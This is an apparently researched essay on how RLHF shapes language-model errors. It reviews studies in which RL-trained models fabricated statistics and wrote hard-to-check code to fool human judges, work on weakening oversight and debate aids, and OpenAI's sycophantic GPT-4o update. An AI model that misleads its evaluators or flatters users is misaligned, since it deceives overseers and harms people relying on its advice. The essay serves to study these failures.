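The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within a single argument. After RLHF, the model argued consistently for its wrong answer, using invented statistics or selective quotations from the text. One judge accepted such an answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. Judges also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence.

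In the programming task, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, whereas the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the judge's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had a more tangled structure and fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, the judge accepted the trained model's program but not the starting model's, even though the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%. Because the accepted program was hard to read, the judge had relied on a few simple tests, which were close to what the training had rewarded.

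### The same training with an accurate reward

Wen and colleagues then repeated the PPO training but rewarded the model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Judges assessed the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Judges of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. Both runs used PPO, so the persuasive errors came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. This matches the worked example in which judges miss plausible errors.

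Part of the improvement in the reading task came from judges choosing "not sure", which Wen and colleagues counted as a rejection. Judges often chose it because the accurate reward ignored the arguments, which stayed unconvincing. The accurate reward also relied on an answer key, which is not available for most of what people ask a chatbot.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and concluded that the training setup was unrealistic. The reward models were never given the story the question was about, so they could reward correct answers only by accident. The model being trained was given only the opening of the story, at most a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o checked the shortened stories and found that 86 to 88% of them no longer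 contained enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a model can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original experiment, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the general-reward experiment, giving both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

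Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's group defended the missing information as part of the design, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is true of many judges, and Lang and colleagues' theory of judges with a partial view predicts much the same outcome. But this doesn't justify hiding the story from the model, which developers would normally avoid. The original paper also presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the cuts. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward that doesn't depend on the truth makes wrong answers more convincing, but it doesn't reliably show how much ordinary RLHF does so.

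The case against the programming result is weaker. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on the programs may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

They did not repeat the human study either, so their result is about how often the model errs and not about how convincing its errors are. The 28% of answers that were still wrong after the corrected training might be as persuasive as those in the original experiment, or more so. Suppose they were equally persuasive. By combining the two studies' figures, one can estimate how many wrong answers judges would accept per 100 questions:

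| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 22 | 35 |
| Corrected training, same false positive rates | 24 | 20 |

In the second row, users would encounter slightly fewer undetected errors, even though each remaining error would be much harder to catch. This is only an illustration, since the judges never saw the corrected model's answers.

### Assertive wording

A simpler reason why judges miss errors is the tone of the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, or else authoritative and persuasive. (Two further instructions varied how complex the language was.) Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of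 300 themselves to estimate the true rates. The table leaves out refusals and gives the share of outputs with each kind of error:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstates the request, crowdworkers | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
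| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers flagged more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in the cautious outputs, but only one for every eleven the researchers flagged in the assertive outputs. The assertive outputs looked the most accurate to the crowdworkers but had the most errors by the researchers' count. The cautious outputs were often shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

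The researchers' figures come from only about 60 outputs per instruction, so two or three outputs could account for a difference of a few points. The researchers were also not neutral, since they had a hypothesis about assertiveness. But the gap between the two groups in the assertive condition is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But the pay rates imply that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair of outputs, while looking for seven kinds of error in each output. These hurried workers also let their general impression of an output affect their ratings. When the researchers slipped in outputs written for a different prompt, the workers marked them down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although an off-topic statement can still be true.

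The reward model can carry this bias into training. In a separate experiment, other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive outputs also received higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because good answers seem more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on whether RLHF has actually made models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. But the models differ in pretraining and in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

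### Stronger models and judges with help

Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were already small when the study appeared. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but they may also produce more convincing arguments for the mistakes they make. The judges worked alone and under time limits. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ with more or less capable judges, or with feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong.

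People can notice more errors when they have help. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier work in which people who read a model's critique alongside a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. Another approach is debate, in which two copies of a model defend opposing answers in front of a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with Claude Opus 4.5 and 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

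Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and groups of judges who read a debate and then took a weighted vote reached 65.3%. In another condition, meant to resemble the judgments behind RLHF, a single copy of the model argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The model argued for the true and the false statement in separate runs, so a judge who always believed it would have scored about 50%, and the actual judges did no better.

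Even with a debate to read, individual judges were wrong 42% of the time. Earlier results on debate are also mixed. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which short debates did not help judges, using the same reading-comprehension dataset as Wen's group. They also cite a study in which debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge.

The experiment also involved no training, and its models argued for whichever side they were assigned. An aid that works against assigned advocates may not work against errors that training has unintentionally made persuasive. Wen and colleagues saw this problem when they tested an automatic detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In earlier work, the detector was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs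 from the model Wen and colleagues had trained.

Using other models as judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70% of AI judges' errors were false positives, which reward wrong answers. Neither study measured whether RLHF makes a current model's errors harder to notice.

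### Why probability is not enough

The earlier comparisons counted confident errors using the probability of a short answer. Those counts would not have shown the change in the reading task at all, because the wrong option was the same before and after training, and it was the argument that fooled people. A model can also be almost certain of an answer that many readers would reject at a glance. For example, Qwen3-8B confidently answers that Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan, which few people who live there would believe.

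If a model assigns a low probability to a persuasive error, software could flag the error for a reader who would otherwise accept it. If the probability is high, both the software and the reader will miss it. Wen and colleagues recorded the judges' confidence but did not report the model's probabilities, so their results don't show which case is more common.

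## Tests of whether errors become more human-like or less random

People find it easier to guard against mistakes they can anticipate. Human mistakes tend to come in clusters at the edge of someone's knowledge, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They are also likely to answer "I don't know" to some calculus questions. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that language models' mistakes don't cluster around particular subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The paper also argues that models are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

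The difference matters because existing safeguards suit human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because they make errors if they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments to make sure none stay inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders call for new safeguards against models' odd mistakes and for research on making those mistakes more human. They suggest that methods similar to RLHF could do this by penalizing a model more for less intelligible mistakes, but they report no test of the idea.

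Schneier and Sanders's account of model errors is too simple in places. Zhou and colleagues found that models failed more often on questions that people considered harder, so the errors had a pattern, although models also failed some of the easiest questions. Schneier and Sanders themselves list model errors that look human. Models change their answers when the wording of a question changes, as people do in opinion polls, and they guess familiar place names when asked about more exotic locations. Some tricks for getting models to break their rules, such as claiming that a request is a joke, also work on people. Others, such as posing a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters, would not.

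### Whether human-like errors would be better

By the odds equation, a heavier penalty on unintelligible mistakes should make intelligible ones a larger share of the remaining errors. People often miss intelligible mistakes, so this shift would not necessarily make errors easier to catch. A reader who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't correct a model that agrees, but would reject a claim that cabbages eat goats. Absurd mistakes also warn readers that a model is unreliable. If training removed them without adding plausible ones, users would face fewer errors but have less reason to check for the rest.

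Many human safeguards also rely on a second person not making the same mistake as the first. If a model tended to make the same mistakes as its human reviewer, the reviewer would catch fewer of them.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, ask whether some human-like errors are desirable. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to answer two, although in the story Noah took them. Such questions, called semantic illusions, are designed to mislead. In ordinary conversation, people often let small slips pass, and a model could do the same. Correcting every slip would limit the spread of false information but might make the model tiresome to talk to.

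### Biases before and after tuning

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in human judgment, so researchers can test whether post-training makes models err in the same ways. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested for three of these errors in *Instructed to Bias*.

In the decoy effect, an option that nobody should want changes what people choose. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a third phone that costs $400 and has a rating of 50 makes people more likely to choose the $350 phone, even though the third phone is worse than the $350 phone in both respects.

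The certainty effect is people's tendency to overvalue a certain outcome. When people choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, they tend to take the chance of $4,000, which is worth more on average. If the probabilities rise to 80% and 100%, they tend to take the certain $3,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent. People tend to accept the argument anyway because they know the conclusion is true. When the same argument uses invented words such as "zint" and "thade", they don't know whether the conclusion is true.

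Itzhak and colleagues wrote hundreds of prompts for each test, some with the misleading element and some without. For the decoy and certainty effects, the bias score is the rate at which the model picks the option people shift towards when the misleading element is present, minus the rate when it is absent. A model that picks the option 90% of the time with a decoy and 70% without one scores 0.20. For belief bias, the score is how much more often the model judges an argument correctly when the conclusion's believability agrees with the logic than when the same kind of argument uses invented words. A positive score indicates a bias in the same direction as people's, and a negative score indicates one in the opposite direction.

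| Model | Decoy beside the expensive option | Decoy beside the cheap option | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 base | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
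| Mistral base | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The tuned models scored higher than their base models on certainty and belief in all three families, though a few differences were not statistically significant. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't require RLHF. Itzhak and colleagues treat davinci-003 as the version of GPT-3 that added RLHF. Its certainty score was nearly three times that of davinci-002, but OpenAI never disclosed everything that changed between the two.

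A bias score near zero doesn't show that a base model reasoned well, since a model that ignores the content of the question also scores near zero. In the decoy test, the GPT-3 base model chose the last option almost every time, a pattern unlike a human bias. On the logic questions, the GPT-3 models became more accurate as they became more biased. Tuning may therefore have moved the models from giving answers that had little to do with the question to responding to it with human-like errors.

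Tuning also produced an error that doesn't resemble a human one. Without a decoy, Flan-T5 chose the more expensive of two products nearly 100% of the time. When offered a decoy that cost even more, the model sometimes chose it instead, even though it was clearly the worse buy.

Itzhak and colleagues read the tuned models' written answers, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. This difference weakens the comparison, and it also affects other studies of base models. They also tried adding a few sample questions about unrelated choices to the prompt, such as whether to buy a white or a black shirt. With these samples, the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above Mistral-Instruct's 0.29 without them. For this bias, the samples had about as much effect on Mistral as tuning did, though the other base models' scores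 stayed low.

### Human-like errors that disappeared in ChatGPT

Hagendorff and colleagues found the opposite trend in later models. They gave ten OpenAI models 150 problems that are harder than they look, and 455 people attempted a random selection of the same problems. One problem asks when a cave was half full if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill it. The right answer is 59 days, but many people halve the total and answer 30. The researchers call this kind of mistake intuitive and every other wrong or evasive answer atypical.

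The table gives percentages of all answers, except in the last column. Where the paper doesn't state the atypical share, it is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive error | Atypical error | Intuitive share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3-curie, a smaller model | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
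| davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% | 40% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to answer briefly | 88% | 10% | 2% | 83% |

As the GPT-3 models grew, intuitive errors replaced atypical ones, and davinci-003 made almost the same mix of errors as people. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003 for chat, so the two are probably similar in size. ChatGPT-3.5 was much more accurate, but 26% of its answers were atypical errors, up from 15% for davinci-003. In this comparison, further post-training made the remaining errors less human-like.

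Much of the change in the mix of errors may come from written reasoning. ChatGPT usually worked through a problem before answering, whereas davinci-003 replied with a short phrase. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, a larger share of its errors were atypical without any further training, because it often chose a poor method or carried it out badly. When they told ChatGPT-4 to answer briefly, most of its few errors were intuitive again. A prompt can therefore change the kind of error about as much as a new model does.

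Reasoning doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, since ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well when it had to answer briefly. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest improved RLHF and practice on similar problems as possible causes. Practice can help quickly, since two solved examples in the prompt raised davinci-003's accuracy on one type of problem from 2% to 92%. But ChatGPT also did better on 50 semantic illusions, which vary too much to learn from a few examples. Davinci-003 fell for 72% of them and answered 18% correctly, while ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% correctly and ChatGPT-4 88%.

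The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found strong human-like biases in davinci-003, but they differ on later models. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-4 still had a certainty score of 0.20, down from davinci-003's 0.43 in the same format. When the decoy was next to the expensive option, GPT-4 scored 0.38 and davinci-003 scored zero. Their format encouraged short answers, which also brought back some intuitive errors in the other study. The decoy questions also have no correct answer, so training a model to be correct would do little to reduce the decoy's effect. The lack of correct answers can't be the whole explanation, because the logic questions do have them and GPT-4's belief scores were only slightly lower than davinci-003's.

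In a more recent comparison, the pattern still depends on the task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. When judging how common words are, the models showed signs of the availability heuristic, which means overestimating how common something is because it comes to mind easily. On a logic puzzle that tempts people to look only for confirming evidence, they did significantly better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

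None of this shows what RLHF does by itself. Itzhak and colleagues assume that davinci-002 was trained without RLHF and davinci-003 with it, but Hagendorff and colleagues write that OpenAI had used RLHF since davinci-002. If so, comparing the two models doesn't show the effect of introducing RLHF. Even if Itzhak and colleagues are right, human-like errors increased when RLHF was introduced and decreased at the next step, which also used it. What the feedback rewarded, or some other change in training, must have mattered more than the use of RLHF itself.

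### Swapping the tuning data

If tuned models are more biased than base models, the bias could come from the tuning data, or tuning could bring out a tendency the base model already had. To separate these explanations, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the examples, for a total of 12 tuned models.

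They then scored each model on 32 biases and calculated how far apart the models' sets of scores were. Models with the same tuning data should have similar scores if that data determined the biases, while models with the same base should have similar scores if the base model did.

| How the models are grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
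| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |
| By tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 12% |

The base model mattered about three times as much as the tuning data, and only the grouping by base model was statistically significant on these scores. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Still, a difference of 12% leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the effect of the base model includes more than its pretraining text.

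On the certainty and belief tests, both base models scored close to zero before tuning. With tuning, T5's score for valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32, the opposite of the human bias. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the models kept the direction associated with their base model. Tuning therefore made the biases appear, and the base model largely determined their direction.

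This result fits the earlier finding that tuned models are more biased than their base models, but it contradicts the idea that tuning generally makes models err like people. A reward designed to produce human-like errors might therefore work on one base model and fail on another. All the tuning in the main experiment was supervised, so preference training might change biases more or less than these datasets did.

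### Training on human choices

A more direct way to get human-like errors is to train a model on people's behavior, including their mistakes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, learned to predict the choice each person made.

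For people whose choices were not in the training data, Centaur gave the actual choice a geometric mean probability of 64% (converted from the published log-likelihoods), compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialized psychological models. Centaur also predicted answers to logical reasoning questions better than Llama did, although the researchers had kept such questions out of the training data.

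Centaur reproduced at least one human weakness. In a study based on economic games, people predicted other people's moves well but struggled to predict an artificial player whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur did too, predicting human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial one with 35%. In a gambling task where Centaur had to act on its own earlier choices, it scored an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8.

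These results suggest that imitation can teach a model some human errors, but most of the results measure how well the model fits all human choices, both good and bad. A model could predict people's sensible choices well and still make different mistakes from theirs. Centaur kept its performance on standard machine-learning benchmarks, so learning from fallible people didn't make it generally less capable. RLHF gives a model much less information about human mistakes, because labelers pick the answer they prefer and don't show the mistakes they would make themselves.

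### Splitting error into bias and variance

When Schneier and Sanders call model errors random, they mean that people can't predict which subjects will cause them. A model could still make such errors systematically, giving the same wrong answer on every attempt.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much a model's errors vary between attempts. They split the error on each question into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that changes from one attempt to the next, called variance. (Bias here has nothing to do with the psychological biases above.) Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

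$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

For a set of questions, they add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error.

For example, suppose a model answers a question with four options ten times, and the right answer is A. Each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance from the right answer, where each wrong choice has a squared distance of 2. The bias term is the squared distance between the average of the ten answers and the right answer, and the rest of the error is variance.

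| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The two middle rows have the same error rate, but error incoherence is higher when the wrong answers are scattered. Hägele and colleagues got similar results with this squared-distance version and two others. Their main multiple-choice results use a version based on KL divergence.

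### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason before they answer. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

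In every model and setting, error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Because models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence.

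The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became less incoherent, while incoherence on the hardest questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

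The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance, the random part of the error, fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. In the third row of the table, averaging groups of four would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and leave the bias term at 0.48, so error incoherence would fall from 60% to 27%. Schneier and Sanders recommend a similar safeguard, which is to ask a model the same question in slightly different ways and combine the replies. This would do little about the confident errors in Huang and colleagues' study, most of which recurred when the researchers asked again. Averaging is also impractical when a model takes actions it can't undo.

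### What a high share of variance means

Hägele and colleagues present their results as evidence that advanced systems may fail more like industrial accidents than like machines pursuing the wrong goal. The blogger RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. Yet it almost never errs and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments.

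Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that a model with so little bias would still be less worrying, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between attempts. He made an exception for models that developers had trained towards a harmful goal. He also defended the results on model size, but agreed that the relationship is complex. In the discussion below RobertM's post, a member of the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence is inconsistent, and that the effect of longer tasks is their most robust finding.

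The worked example supports part of RobertM's objection. In the second and fourth rows, the model's only wrong answer is B, yet error incoherence rises from 40% to 90% because the model gives that answer less often. When a model gives only one wrong answer to a question, this version of error incoherence equals the share of right answers. Training that improved accuracy could therefore appear to make errors more random even if the wrong answers never changed. Researchers would also have to compare the wrong answers with one another to find out whether they had changed.

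Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not every effect of the question itself. Another critic suggested that a short chain of reasoning may lead to only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can lead to more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions work, even if the model were no less stable. This explanation is plausible, and comparing long and short attempts can't rule it out.

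The study compares reasoning lengths and model sizes, not the same model before and after feedback training, so it can't show whether RLHF makes errors more or less random. Under the odds equation, strong optimization should make errors more repetitive. Researchers could test this by asking each checkpoint of an open family such as Tülu 3 the same questions 30 times and checking whether the wrong answers became more alike on questions the model got wrong at every checkpoint.

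### The experiment that the essay proposes

A limited search found no experiment that tests Schneier and Sanders's proposal by penalizing unintelligible mistakes more than human-like ones. Centaur and the models in *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too* (2024) come close to the goal but learn by imitation. In the 2024 paper, language models wrote sentences containing grammatical errors to train grammar-correction programs. When the researchers labeled 100 of the generated Estonian sentences, the mix of errors from Llama-based models looked more human than the mix from GPT models, but the generated data contained too few word-order mistakes and too few missing punctuation marks. These models were also making mistakes on request, which is different from changing the mistakes a model makes when asked for correct answers.

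Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could start with separate reward models like those of Wu and colleagues and add one trained on people's ratings of how understandable a mistake is. They could then train two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for unintelligible mistakes, and compare both the number of human-like mistakes and their share of all mistakes. People would also need to review both models' answers under realistic time limits, since the proposal is useful only if it leads reviewers to miss fewer errors.

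## What deployed systems show

Deployed assistants answer questions from hundreds of millions of people, so users run into failures that no experimenter thought to look for. When a new version makes different errors from the last, outsiders can usually establish that the errors changed but not why, because developers rarely disclose exactly how they trained it and often change the data, the rewards and the product's features all at once.

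Some differences come from context rather than training. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which the context of earlier interactions made four of five models more agreeable. A condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. Developers also change models without changing their names. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same API endpoint (the address through which other software uses a model) twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed.

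### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained one such change in detail. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

OpenAI trains these updates with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with reward signals for, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had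 been holding sycophancy in check.

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and the user ratings. The primary signal gives a candid answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.4. The user ratings give the candid answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the odds equation predicts:

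| Weight on user ratings | Reward for candor | Reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.525 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 62% |

The primary signal penalizes flattery by the same amount in every row, but it counts for less as the weight on user ratings grows. A developer who tested a 25% weight might reasonably accept the result. If a second change then had an effect of the same size, most answers would be flattering. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the weights it gives the signals or said how it combines them.

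In ChatGPT, the person who asked the question also rates the answer, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured that this would worsen the bias towards agreement. In its explanation, OpenAI similarly reported that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

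### How the update passed its checks

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experts try the model, checks its safety and runs an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of people using the current version. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress, and it had no release test for sycophancy.

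Some expert testers noticed that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B test's measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn better ratings, so the test could not have been a fully independent check. If people rate flattering answers higher, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then appears as an improvement in a test based on similar ratings. A useful check needs information that the reward lacks, such as an expert's judgment of whether the praise was deserved.

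By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the updated GPT-4o wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, which OpenAI says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioral problems block a release even when A/B test results look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

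The sequence is good evidence that the update made the model more sycophantic, but the rollback removed all the changes together. Neither post reports a run that left out only the user ratings, and OpenAI says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. The posts contain no error counts, so it is unclear whether flattery replaced other failures or added to them. Still, this is the most direct link between human feedback and a kind of error in a released product, and it comes from the developer, who can inspect the training.

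### Why users may reward flattery

In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues found that people tend to prefer being flattered. This preference increases the damage that user ratings do. The researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model validates a person's actions or self-image. The tests in earlier sections mostly concerned facts or opinions, but social sycophancy often involves questions with no right answer to check against.

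They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is a relative difference, so if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the results for each set of material:

| Material | Number | Result |
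|---|---|---|
| General advice questions | 3,027 | Models validated users 48% more often than people did |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | Models validated the author in 51% of cases |
| Descriptions of potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | Models validated the action in 47% of cases |

One person asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. GPT-4o responded that their intention to clean up was commendable and that the lack of cans was unfortunate. The most popular human reply explained that the park had no cans because visitors were supposed to take their trash home.

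The Reddit result is the easiest to interpret because the community had sided against every poster in the set. A model that always took the user's side would score 100%, so the models did disagree with users fairly often. However, the community's verdict is only a stand-in for the right answer, and people who answer strangers on a forum may be harsher than a good adviser.

The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read about a hypothetical conflict and received either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic response from a model. Others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds. A single interaction with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologize or repair the relationship by up to 28%. Users of the sycophantic model also became more convinced that they were right, as WTOP News' *AI is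 giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) reports.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the study, reports that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. A user who wants to know whether they were fair may not notice this omission.

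When the researchers kept the content but made the wording more neutral, the effect was the same. Telling participants that the response came from an AI made no difference either. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, assertive wording had a large effect on which factual errors people noticed. Training a model to sound less enthusiastic might therefore make its flattery less annoying without improving its advice.

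### How the preference could feed back into training

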